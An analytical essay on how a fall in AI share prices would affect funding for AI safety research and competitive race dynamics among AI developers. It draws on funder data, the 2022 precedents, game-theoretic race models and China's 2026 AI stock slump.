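Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders outside the AI companies expect to give. The last column of the table is a judgment based on where each funder's money comes from.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money | Dependence on AI share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | Moderate |
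| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Shares in OpenAI | High on paper, low at present spending |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Several wealthy donors | Unclear |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Unclear, though it also invests in companies | Unclear |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Over a dozen donors, none of them big AI companies or their staff | Probably lower |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz | High |
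| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | High |
| Six smaller funders | $93 million | Various | Mixed |

Some of these figures are guesses, and a little of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Without Astralis, the same list totals about $570 million for 2025. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes an estimate of about $40 million for 2019. If giving fell to half its 2026 level, it would still be well above the 2025 level. But research groups have been hiring to match the 2026 level, so they would have to lay people off.

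More than half of the money comes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Some of these grants run for two or three years, so grantees will receive part of the 2026 total in later years.

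Moskovitz and Tuna's exposure to AI is harder to estimate. Much of their wealth came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is one of the hyperscalers. According to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, said in November 2022 that Meta shares were a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some people assumed. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that Moskovitz had kept selling Meta shares to diversify but was still somewhat exposed. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organization directed to all causes in 2025.

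The OpenAI Foundation's grants are fairly safe from a fall in OpenAI's value as long as it can turn shares into cash, which is hardest in a crash. The foundation looks like the most exposed funder, but it gives away little relative to what it owns. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and it gave away only about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that it has since approved $1 billion of grants for all causes in eight months. If OpenAI lost 90% of its value, the foundation's holdings would still be worth almost $17 billion, and giving $1 billion a year would take about 6% of that.

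Anthropic's shareholders could soon give more than all the funders in the table combined. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. A 70% fall from the offer price would reduce the value of the founders' pledge to about $34 billion, still many times what the field received in 2026. However, the donors have many other causes in mind, including global health and animal welfare, and nobody knows how much safety research will get or when. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a crash before then would shrink what they could give.

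AI developers also employ safety researchers, who may well cost more than all the philanthropy, but the companies don't publish their safety budgets. Coefficient's letter says that people working on safety at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million per person per year, a team of 300 would cost $600 million a year, excluding computing power.

A developer pays its safety teams from revenue and from money it has already raised. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Later falls in its share price don't change that sum. A company that still needs to raise money every year is in a weaker position. Falling share prices also reduce the value of staff pay, much of which comes in shares.

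Governments depend least on share prices, but their research grants are small. At the time of the UK AI Security Institute's announcement, its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, had raised £27 million and made 60 awards. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so not all of that money is public. In the United States, the federal research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the British institute's counterpart. Its latest awards are about $1.5 million each for one year. Manifund notes that Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. That is far more than the Alignment Project has raised, but it comes from the company most exposed to a fall in capital spending.

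### From a fall in wealth to a cut in grants

Suppose that a funder holds 60% of its wealth in AI shares and 40% in other assets. AI shares fall by 70% and the rest by 20%. Out of every $100, the funder has left

60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.80 = 18 + 32 = $50

so its wealth has halved. If it gives away a fixed share of its current wealth each year, its grant budget halves at once. If it gives a share of its average wealth over three years, the first budget after the crash depends on (100 + 100 + 50) / 3 = 83, a cut of only 17%.

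The table shows the budget over four years relative to its level before the crash. It excludes the funder's own spending and normal investment returns. In the last two columns, wealth recovers half of its loss after a year, as Open Philanthropy's did after 2022.

| Year after the crash | No recovery, current wealth | No recovery, three-year average | Half recovered, current wealth | Half recovered, three-year average |
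|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −50% | −17% | −50% | −17% |
| Second | −50% | −33% | −25% | −25% |
| Third | −50% | −50% | −25% | −33% |
| Fourth | −50% | −50% | −25% | −25% |

Averaging gives grantees two years to adjust, but it can't prevent a lasting cut. It also makes the budget fall further in the third year of the recovery case, long after share prices have started to rise.

Funding for new applicants would fall by a much larger percentage than the total budget. If the funder had already promised half of its usual budget to existing grantees, a 17% cut in the total would reduce new grants by about a third, and a 50% cut would leave no money for them.

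### What happened in 2022

Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about 40% in the first half of 2022 and by roughly half over the whole year. Yet it recommended over $650 million in grants that year, up from about $400 million in 2021, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It had been spending well below what it could afford, so it could still increase its grants, and the crash mainly slowed its planned growth.

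The clearest case is Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 but reduced this to $350 million, still $50 million more than in 2021. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) explains why Open Philanthropy chose to cut this funding. A funder with less money has to demand more good from each dollar. Many malaria-net grants do about equally well, so a slightly higher standard rules out a lot of them. Research grants vary much more, and most of the best ones still pass.

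By that reasoning, safety research should lose less than global health in the next crash. But the argument was stronger in 2022, when the field was small. A funder that triples its safety grants in two years has probably funded more projects that barely meet its standard.

Coefficient also has less financial slack now. Berger and Favaloro's rough model suggested spending 8–10% of remaining assets a year on causes such as GiveWell's charities. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the couple's fortune at $20 billion. Coefficient's 2026 commitments to AI safety and GiveWell come to about $2 billion, or 10% of that fortune, before counting its other causes. Other donors cover part of the cost and some payments will come later, so the true rate is lower. Still, Coefficient would find it much harder to absorb a halving of the couple's wealth than it did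 in 2022.

The loss of FTX's money was far more sudden. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the Future Fund to support work on AI safety, pandemics and other large risks. By September 2022 the fund had committed about $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and others had to return what they had received. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. The fund's collapse more than halved the total funding Open Philanthropy expected for such work.

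Open Philanthropy helped some of the stranded grantees but also paused new commitments to its programmes on catastrophic risks. Longterm Wiki attributes the pause to both FTX's collapse and the fall in Meta's shares. During the pause, staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months and worked out how much they could spend each year for decades. New commitments resumed in early 2023 under a higher standard for grants, and funding for catastrophic risks hardly grew that year.

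FTX failed because of fraud, so its collapse is weak evidence of how an honest funder would behave after a fall in share prices. Its timing is more widely relevant, because a large funder disappeared just when the largest one had lost about half of its assets. A research group with grants from both was less secure than it had seemed.

### Were safety teams cut more than others?

Large technology companies cut staff in 2022 and 2023, after share prices fell and interest rates rose. Several closed small teams that studied the ethics of their products. These closures are the closest precedent for cuts to today's AI safety teams, although the two kinds of team are not the same.

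| Team | Cut to the team | Cut across the company |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | From about 30 people in 2020 to 7 in October 2022 and none in March 2023 | Under 5% |
| Meta, responsible innovation | Disbanded in September 2022, with about two dozen members | 13% |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | Nearly everyone, November 2022 | About 50% |
| Twitter, trust and safety | About 15%, November 2022 | About 50% |

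The first three rows may exaggerate how much more deeply companies cut ethics staff than other staff. Microsoft moved many of its team's members to other groups and kept a separate office for responsible AI, and Meta said most of its team would do similar work elsewhere. Reporters also had more reason to write about a closed ethics team than about one that survived, so the table can't show how often safety staff kept their jobs.

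Twitter's trust and safety department was cut much less than the rest of the company. Its moderators removed illegal and abusive posts, which Twitter could hardly stop doing without losing advertisers and breaking the law. The teams that closed mostly advised other employees. On this evidence, a developer short of money would probably protect the people who test models before release and cut long-term research that no current product needs. But Microsoft was investing heavily in AI when it closed its team, so a shortage of money was not the only cause. Competition can also lead a company to cut safety work, even in a boom.

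### Effects in the other direction

Each dollar of a smaller budget may buy more research than it would have in 2026. If AI developers lay off staff or their shares lose value, safety groups could hire people who are now too expensive. Idle chips would also be cheap to rent. If a group's budget fell by a third and its cost per researcher, including computing, fell by a quarter, it would employ only 11% fewer people (0.67 / 0.75 = 0.89). If its budget fell by half, the cost per researcher would also have to halve for the group to keep its size.

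Some researchers might welcome a contraction because it would also slow the development of more powerful AI. In 2026 the four hyperscalers spent about $400 on capex for each dollar of safety philanthropy. If capex fell by 29% in 2027, the deepest case considered earlier, and safety giving fell by 17%, the ratio would improve to about $340. If safety giving halved instead, the ratio would worsen to about $560. In the milder case capex would still rise, so any cut in safety giving would worsen the ratio.

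Measuring the loss in months gives a similar answer. A 17% budget cut for one year loses about two months of safety research at the old pace, and a 50% cut loses six. In the earlier cases, the slowdown in capex delayed the growth of computing power by about two to five months by the end of 2027. That delay could roughly offset a mild cut in safety budgets, but a deep cut would probably leave safety research further behind. This assumes that research output falls in proportion to funding, which is too pessimistic if researchers become cheaper.

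Donors disagree about whether money would be more or less useful after a crash. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donors' AI shares would probably collapse if advanced AI went badly, just when safety work was most urgent. It also gives the main counterargument, that AI shares are more likely to fall because AI has turned out less powerful than expected, which would leave donors poorer but make the danger less immediate. This counterargument is weaker if shares fall because of interest rates or debt while the models keep improving. In autumn 2026, investors were worried about both, as well as about AI revenue.

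Public money could replace some of the loss, but a fall in share prices would give governments little reason to spend more on safety. It would reduce tax revenue and might make people who had warned about powerful AI look as if they had believed the hype. Governments seem more likely to pay after an accident or attack involving AI, which could happen with or without a crash.

### What funders and grantees can do beforehand

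Diversification does most to limit the damage. If the funder in the example had held 30% of its wealth in AI shares instead of 60%, the same crash would have cost it 35% rather than 50%. It would also gain less if the boom continued: if AI shares doubled and nothing else changed, its wealth would grow by 30% instead of 60%. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) argues that donors should accept the smaller gain, because a crash would hit most of their fellow donors at the same moment and make each remaining dollar more valuable. But when Anthropic's staff could sell shares in April 2026, they offered fewer than buyers wanted. Staff who held on did well, since the company's value rose sharply over the following months.

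By default, Coefficient, along with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gives the shares it receives from investments in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that funding for AI policy doesn't depend on those companies' success. This also keeps the safety budget from rising and falling with the companies.

A reserve as small as half of one normal year's grants can let a funder cut its giving gradually. If a funder that normally gives $100 million a year loses half its wealth, it could give $83 million in the first year and $67 million in the second instead of going straight to $50 million. This would cost an extra $50 million, which the funder could set aside in short-term government bonds while share prices are high.

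Multi-year grants protect research that takes years to produce results. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Lewars advises donors to work out how much they can safely promise for two years, since a grant followed by nothing can be worse than no grant. But promises to existing groups leave less for new ones after a crash, and FTX's grantees learned that a funder can run out of money before it pays what it promised, so a grantee is safest if it receives the money at the start.

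Grantees can also check whether their funders are independent of one another. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments from several funders to FAR.AI, a safety research group whose supporters include Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that all the money for its main round in 2025 came from Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. In 2026, Moskovitz provided $29 million of the round's $63 million, so a group with grants from both Coefficient and the fund may now depend on him for both.

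Some donors have been giving early because they expect Anthropic's staff to donate large sums to the field in 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes this reasoning and warns that the windfall could shrink if the bubble burst. Giving early would still have one advantage, because shares donated before a crash are worth more. The danger is that research groups expand on the assumption that someone else will pay their staff in 2027. They could reduce this risk by renting offices and chips on short contracts and keeping perhaps a year's worth of cash.

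### Whether a media signal should trigger these steps

Press coverage changes the estimated risk too little to affect most of these decisions. In the earlier calculation, it raised the estimated chance of a crash within a year from 10% to about 14% for the Nasdaq, and from 25% to 33% for the parts of the AI industry that rose fastest. A precaution that would save a funder $10 million in a crash is worth up to $1 million a year at a 10% risk and up to $1.4 million at 14%, so the coverage changes the decision only if the precaution costs between those two amounts. For the fastest-rising parts of the industry, the range is $2.5 million to $3.3 million.

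Small precautions such as a modest reserve make sense without a warning, and a funder with most of its wealth in one company has good reason to diversify anyway. Drastic ones, such as freezing new grants, need much stronger evidence. A funder that had stopped making grants when stories about an "AI bubble" peaked in November 2025 would have withheld money for a year in which the field's funding roughly tripled and the Nasdaq rose. Many Anthropic employees couldn't act on even a reliable warning, because they can't yet sell their shares.

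The value of a funder's own assets, which it can check every day, is a better trigger for limiting grants than news counts or sentiment indices. A funder can decide in advance that if its assets fall by, say, 25%, it will stop making new multi-year commitments but leave existing grants unchanged. Grantees can ask what the rule is and watch for public statements. For example, Berger and Favaloro announced in July 2022 that Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen 40%, four months before the organization paused new commitments on catastrophic risks.

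## What a contraction would do to race dynamics

AI developers have a reason to hurry because a rival might get ahead, and hurrying may make them take less care with safety. A funding contraction could ease this pressure by slowing everyone down and removing some competitors, or increase it by making the remaining developers more desperate. AI developers as large as those of 2026 have never been through a contraction, so most of the arguments are theoretical. The most direct evidence comes from one behavioural experiment and from what Chinese companies did when AI shares slumped in China.

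### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

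A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a disaster risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

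s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they mind losing more, or when capability matters less than cutting corners.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety level, s, to its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead accepts a 60% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, it accepts an 80% risk.

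The table applies the formulas with µ = 1, so that skipping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability. The percentages are useful only for comparing cases.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk, no capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
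| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If a contraction reduced five teams to three and changed nothing else, the risk would fall. If it also doubled the teams' enmity, the risk would be higher than it was with five. When all capabilities are known, even a drop to two teams would barely make up for the extra enmity.

### Fewer teams, or more desperate ones

The investor Ruchir Sharma expects a few of about 70,000 AI startups to survive the shake-out after the bubble bursts, according to a Chinese translation of his October essay in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). But most startups build products on other companies' AI systems and are not racing to build the most powerful AI, so thousands of them could fail without changing the number of teams in the model. That number would fall only if one of the few leading developers closed, merged or gave up frontier research.

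A contraction would probably raise enmity for some developers but not others. Google can lose the AI race and still have a search business, while a developer that depends on its next funding round may not survive. According to Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman argues that being first will matter only in some areas. If he is right, enmity should be fairly low in good times, but a contraction could raise it by making second place unprofitable.

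A newer model makes it possible to compare the two effects. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces that risk by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle:

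hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π / (Π + N × B)

N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from arriving a month earlier, Π the prize, and B the value a lab keeps whether or not it wins. A higher hurdle means a faster race. The first two rows below use Gan's numbers, and each of the others changes one input.

| Case | Hurdle, % a month |
|---|---|
| Three labs | 8.3 |
| Two labs | 5.0 |
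| Two labs, with a discount rate of 16% a year instead of 3% | 7.2 |
| Two labs, and the loser keeps nothing (B = 0) | 8.0 |
| Three labs, and the losers keep nothing | 15.8 |

In Gan's example with three labs, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field, and the chance of catastrophe during that period is 75%. With two labs, the period lasts about 28 months and the chance is 53%. These probabilities are illustrative and are not estimates of the real risk.

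Losing one of the three labs would ease the race a good deal, but most of the benefit would disappear if the other two had to fight for survival. If all three survived and the losers stood to get nothing, the hurdle would nearly double. A rate of 16%, about what investors demanded on CoreWeave's bonds in November 2026, would cancel about two-thirds of the benefit.

In this model, a general fall in valuations would not slow the race. If the prize and the value that losers keep both halve, the hurdle stays the same, because it depends on how much worse off the loser would be relative to the winner.

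### Slower computing and its price

The earlier estimates suggest that even a 50% cut in planned capex would leave computing power only about five months behind its expected growth at the end of 2027. Some writers on AI forecasting expect a crash to delay very powerful AI modestly, mainly by reducing the money available to invest. The extra months would help if safety researchers kept their budgets, but the delay alone would not make developers more careful, since they could neglect safety just as much at a slower pace.

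Whether less computing makes AI safer depends on how safety and performance respond to it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competing developers divide their computing between the two. They assume that safety gets harder as systems become more capable, with a number θ for how much harder. When the developers are identical, dearer computing raises safety only if

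θ > α / β

where α measures how strongly safety improves with computing and β does the same for performance. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and a developer halves all its computing without changing the split. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 0.5, they fall by 16%. Nobody has measured θ for the leading AI systems, so theory alone can't settle whether scarcer computing would be safer.

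A contraction could also make computing cheaper for developers with cash, which could rent idle chips, and more expensive for those that have to borrow. Jensen and colleagues find that very cheap computing for a single developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win easily and spend freely on safety. A smaller advantage can make a disaster more likely. In this model, a contraction is therefore safest if it leaves one developer far ahead, but the model ignores the great deal of power that developer would hold.

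### Revenue, early release and staff

Developers already feel pressure to release early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this pressure spreads when one company shortens its safety testing to release sooner and others follow to avoid falling behind. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, yet their relative positions hardly change.

Scarcer funding should strengthen this pressure on companies that need revenue to replace investors' money. A three-month delay for testing does little harm when another funding round is certain, but a company with six months of cash may not be able to wait. The effect would be weaker where customers can recognise an unsafe product. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. Hospitals and banks may also insist on testing. But customers are much less likely to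 notice dangers that appear only in rare cases or after release.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

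Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players took about as many unsafe steps at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players. The odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this link was clear in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

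The researchers found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. Players also risked only their winnings and couldn't go bankrupt. The result about opponents is firmer, and it suggests that one struggling developer could affect the others. If it released a poorly tested model to raise revenue, healthier companies might do the same.

Staff would probably move from the weaker developers to the richest ones. Anthropic, for example, could use the cash from its listing to hire while others were laying people off. New staff would help a rich developer extend its lead, and a larger lead reduces risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the new staff would also bring knowledge of their former employers' methods, which could narrow the gap between the surviving leaders.

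### If open-weight models lose their sponsors

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Schwartz (2026), in *Why China's AI bubble is bursting*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese labs give models away and charge for computing. The resulting price competition has raised doubts in both China and the United States about whether revenue can pay for more powerful models.

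If sponsors withdrew, the leading developers could charge more and would have fewer close followers, which should ease the pressure to release early. In Gan's model, however, openness can slow the race. If every lab immediately published all its research, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that labs would slow to the pace they would choose together, taking 69 months instead of 18. But that result requires complete and immediate publication, and a developer that releases a finished model while keeping its research methods private still has a head start. Losing today's open-weight models would therefore probably ease the race slightly, although outside safety researchers would lose models that they can study freely.

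Large sponsors of free AI models may not withdraw. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, lost 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) on its AI laboratory and applications in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of 4.4 billion yuan, but still released a new Qwen model in September (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). An independent startup with the same losses would be much more likely to stop giving its models away.

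### State support in the United States

American developers depend heavily on private money, but the government already has reasons to support them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence", citing the ability of his company's Mythos model to find weaknesses in computer systems. Amodei was arguing for policies to address the dangers, but an official could cite the same ability to argue for rescuing the developers.

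In an essay translated in 虎嗅网's *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison writes that the US government is an increasingly important customer of the leading AI companies and that they have close ties to the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. He adds that President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have all been trying to make the government a major shareholder.

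A government contract or investment could make a developer less desperate by raising what Gan's model calls B, the value the developer keeps if a rival wins. The government could also require safety tests in return. But its support would keep a competitor in business that might otherwise have closed, and the government might care most about staying ahead of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Government support would therefore ease the race only if its terms rewarded caution more than speed.

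The government could much more easily afford to save one or two developers than the whole construction boom. Replacing half of the four largest hyperscalers' 2026 capex would cost about $365 billion a year. Military buyers would also want specific systems and have little reason to pay for chips that run consumer chatbots.

### China's slump and its spending

China offers an early test of what happens when AI shares crash. The STAR 50 index had fallen 40% by late October with no obvious trigger. *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment. The slump was small in money terms. *China's AI Bubble Burst* (Baker, 2026) compares the $480 billion loss with the $500 billion Alphabet alone lost in one day that month.

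The largest Chinese companies kept building. Alibaba's capex in the third quarter was 60% higher than a year earlier, and Tencent's capex payments rose 257%. Together they spent 131.9 billion yuan, or almost $20 billion, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！* (2026). They may have committed much of that money before the crash, so their plans afterwards are better evidence of how they responded to it. In November, Alibaba's managers still expected their heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, while Tencent's managers expected spending to stay near its current peak through 2027, according to CFi.CN's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026).

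Alibaba warned that it might reduce its long-term plans for computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, attributed this to changing rules on computing in different countries, including new export controls, not to the fall in share prices. For Alibaba and Tencent, access to chips seems to have mattered more than the stock market. Both say Chinese chips can now run their models efficiently, and Alibaba expects its own chips to support the training of very large models from early 2027.

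Smaller companies are more exposed. Hong Hao, an investor in Hong Kong, told Reuters that the crash would stop many companies from listing. Shares in the chipmakers MetaX and Moore Threads had halved since July. If such companies can't raise money, the supply of Chinese chips may grow more slowly just as large developers come to depend on it.

The Chinese state could probably fill this gap more cheaply than Washington could fill its own. Replacing half of Alibaba's and Tencent's capex at the third-quarter rate would cost about $40 billion a year, a ninth of the American figure. But state-backed investors had been selling shares during the rally to restrain prices, which is a different policy from rescuing companies after a crash. State funding might also fail to produce enough advanced chips, however large it was.

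A fall in both markets would therefore slow both countries only if it reduced capex in both. The table shows how different cuts might affect the race, assuming that American developers are ahead. These effects are inferred from the models and have not been observed.

| Where capex falls | Gap between the countries | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | Narrows | American developers and officials accept more risk to stay ahead |
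| China only | Widens | Less pressure on American developers, more on Chinese ones |
| Both, by similar proportions | Changes little | Both sides slow down, but neither has much more reason to take care |

The first case seems the most dangerous. It could happen if American investors stopped funding AI while Chinese companies kept building with their own revenue or state help. But American companies spend so much more that they could cut deeply and still add more computing power than their Chinese competitors.

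### Agreeing to slow down

A contraction might also give rivals a chance to agree on a slower pace, which many already said in 2026 that they wanted. After Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework by July, but *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the pace of development, and Gan calculates that it would not slow the race.

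Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government pressure. They find that firms can hold back more easily when the danger is high, when safety research advances quickly and when they care more about distant profits. A contraction could slow safety research by cutting its budgets, and it could make surviving this year more urgent to firms than profits in 2035.

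Hidden progress makes restraint harder still, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that teams usually take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, but in their model each team chooses its safety level only once. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond, which is closer to how an agreement would work. A contraction that pushed developers to hide their progress from investors and rivals would therefore make an agreement harder to keep.

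Some campaigners see the months after a crash as the best time to pass binding limits on AI, because AI companies would have less money and political influence. This is plausible if the public blames the companies for its losses. But a government trying to revive the economy may be reluctant to restrict an industry that is laying off workers, and the crash may have discredited warnings about powerful AI.

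An international agreement would also need trust, which money troubles could damage. A Fudan University analysis noted that Anthropic had called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing for a listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. It said outside observers had linked the company's safety arguments to its valuation. An American developer that called for a pause after running short of money would give Chinese officials more reason to suspect it wanted time to catch up.
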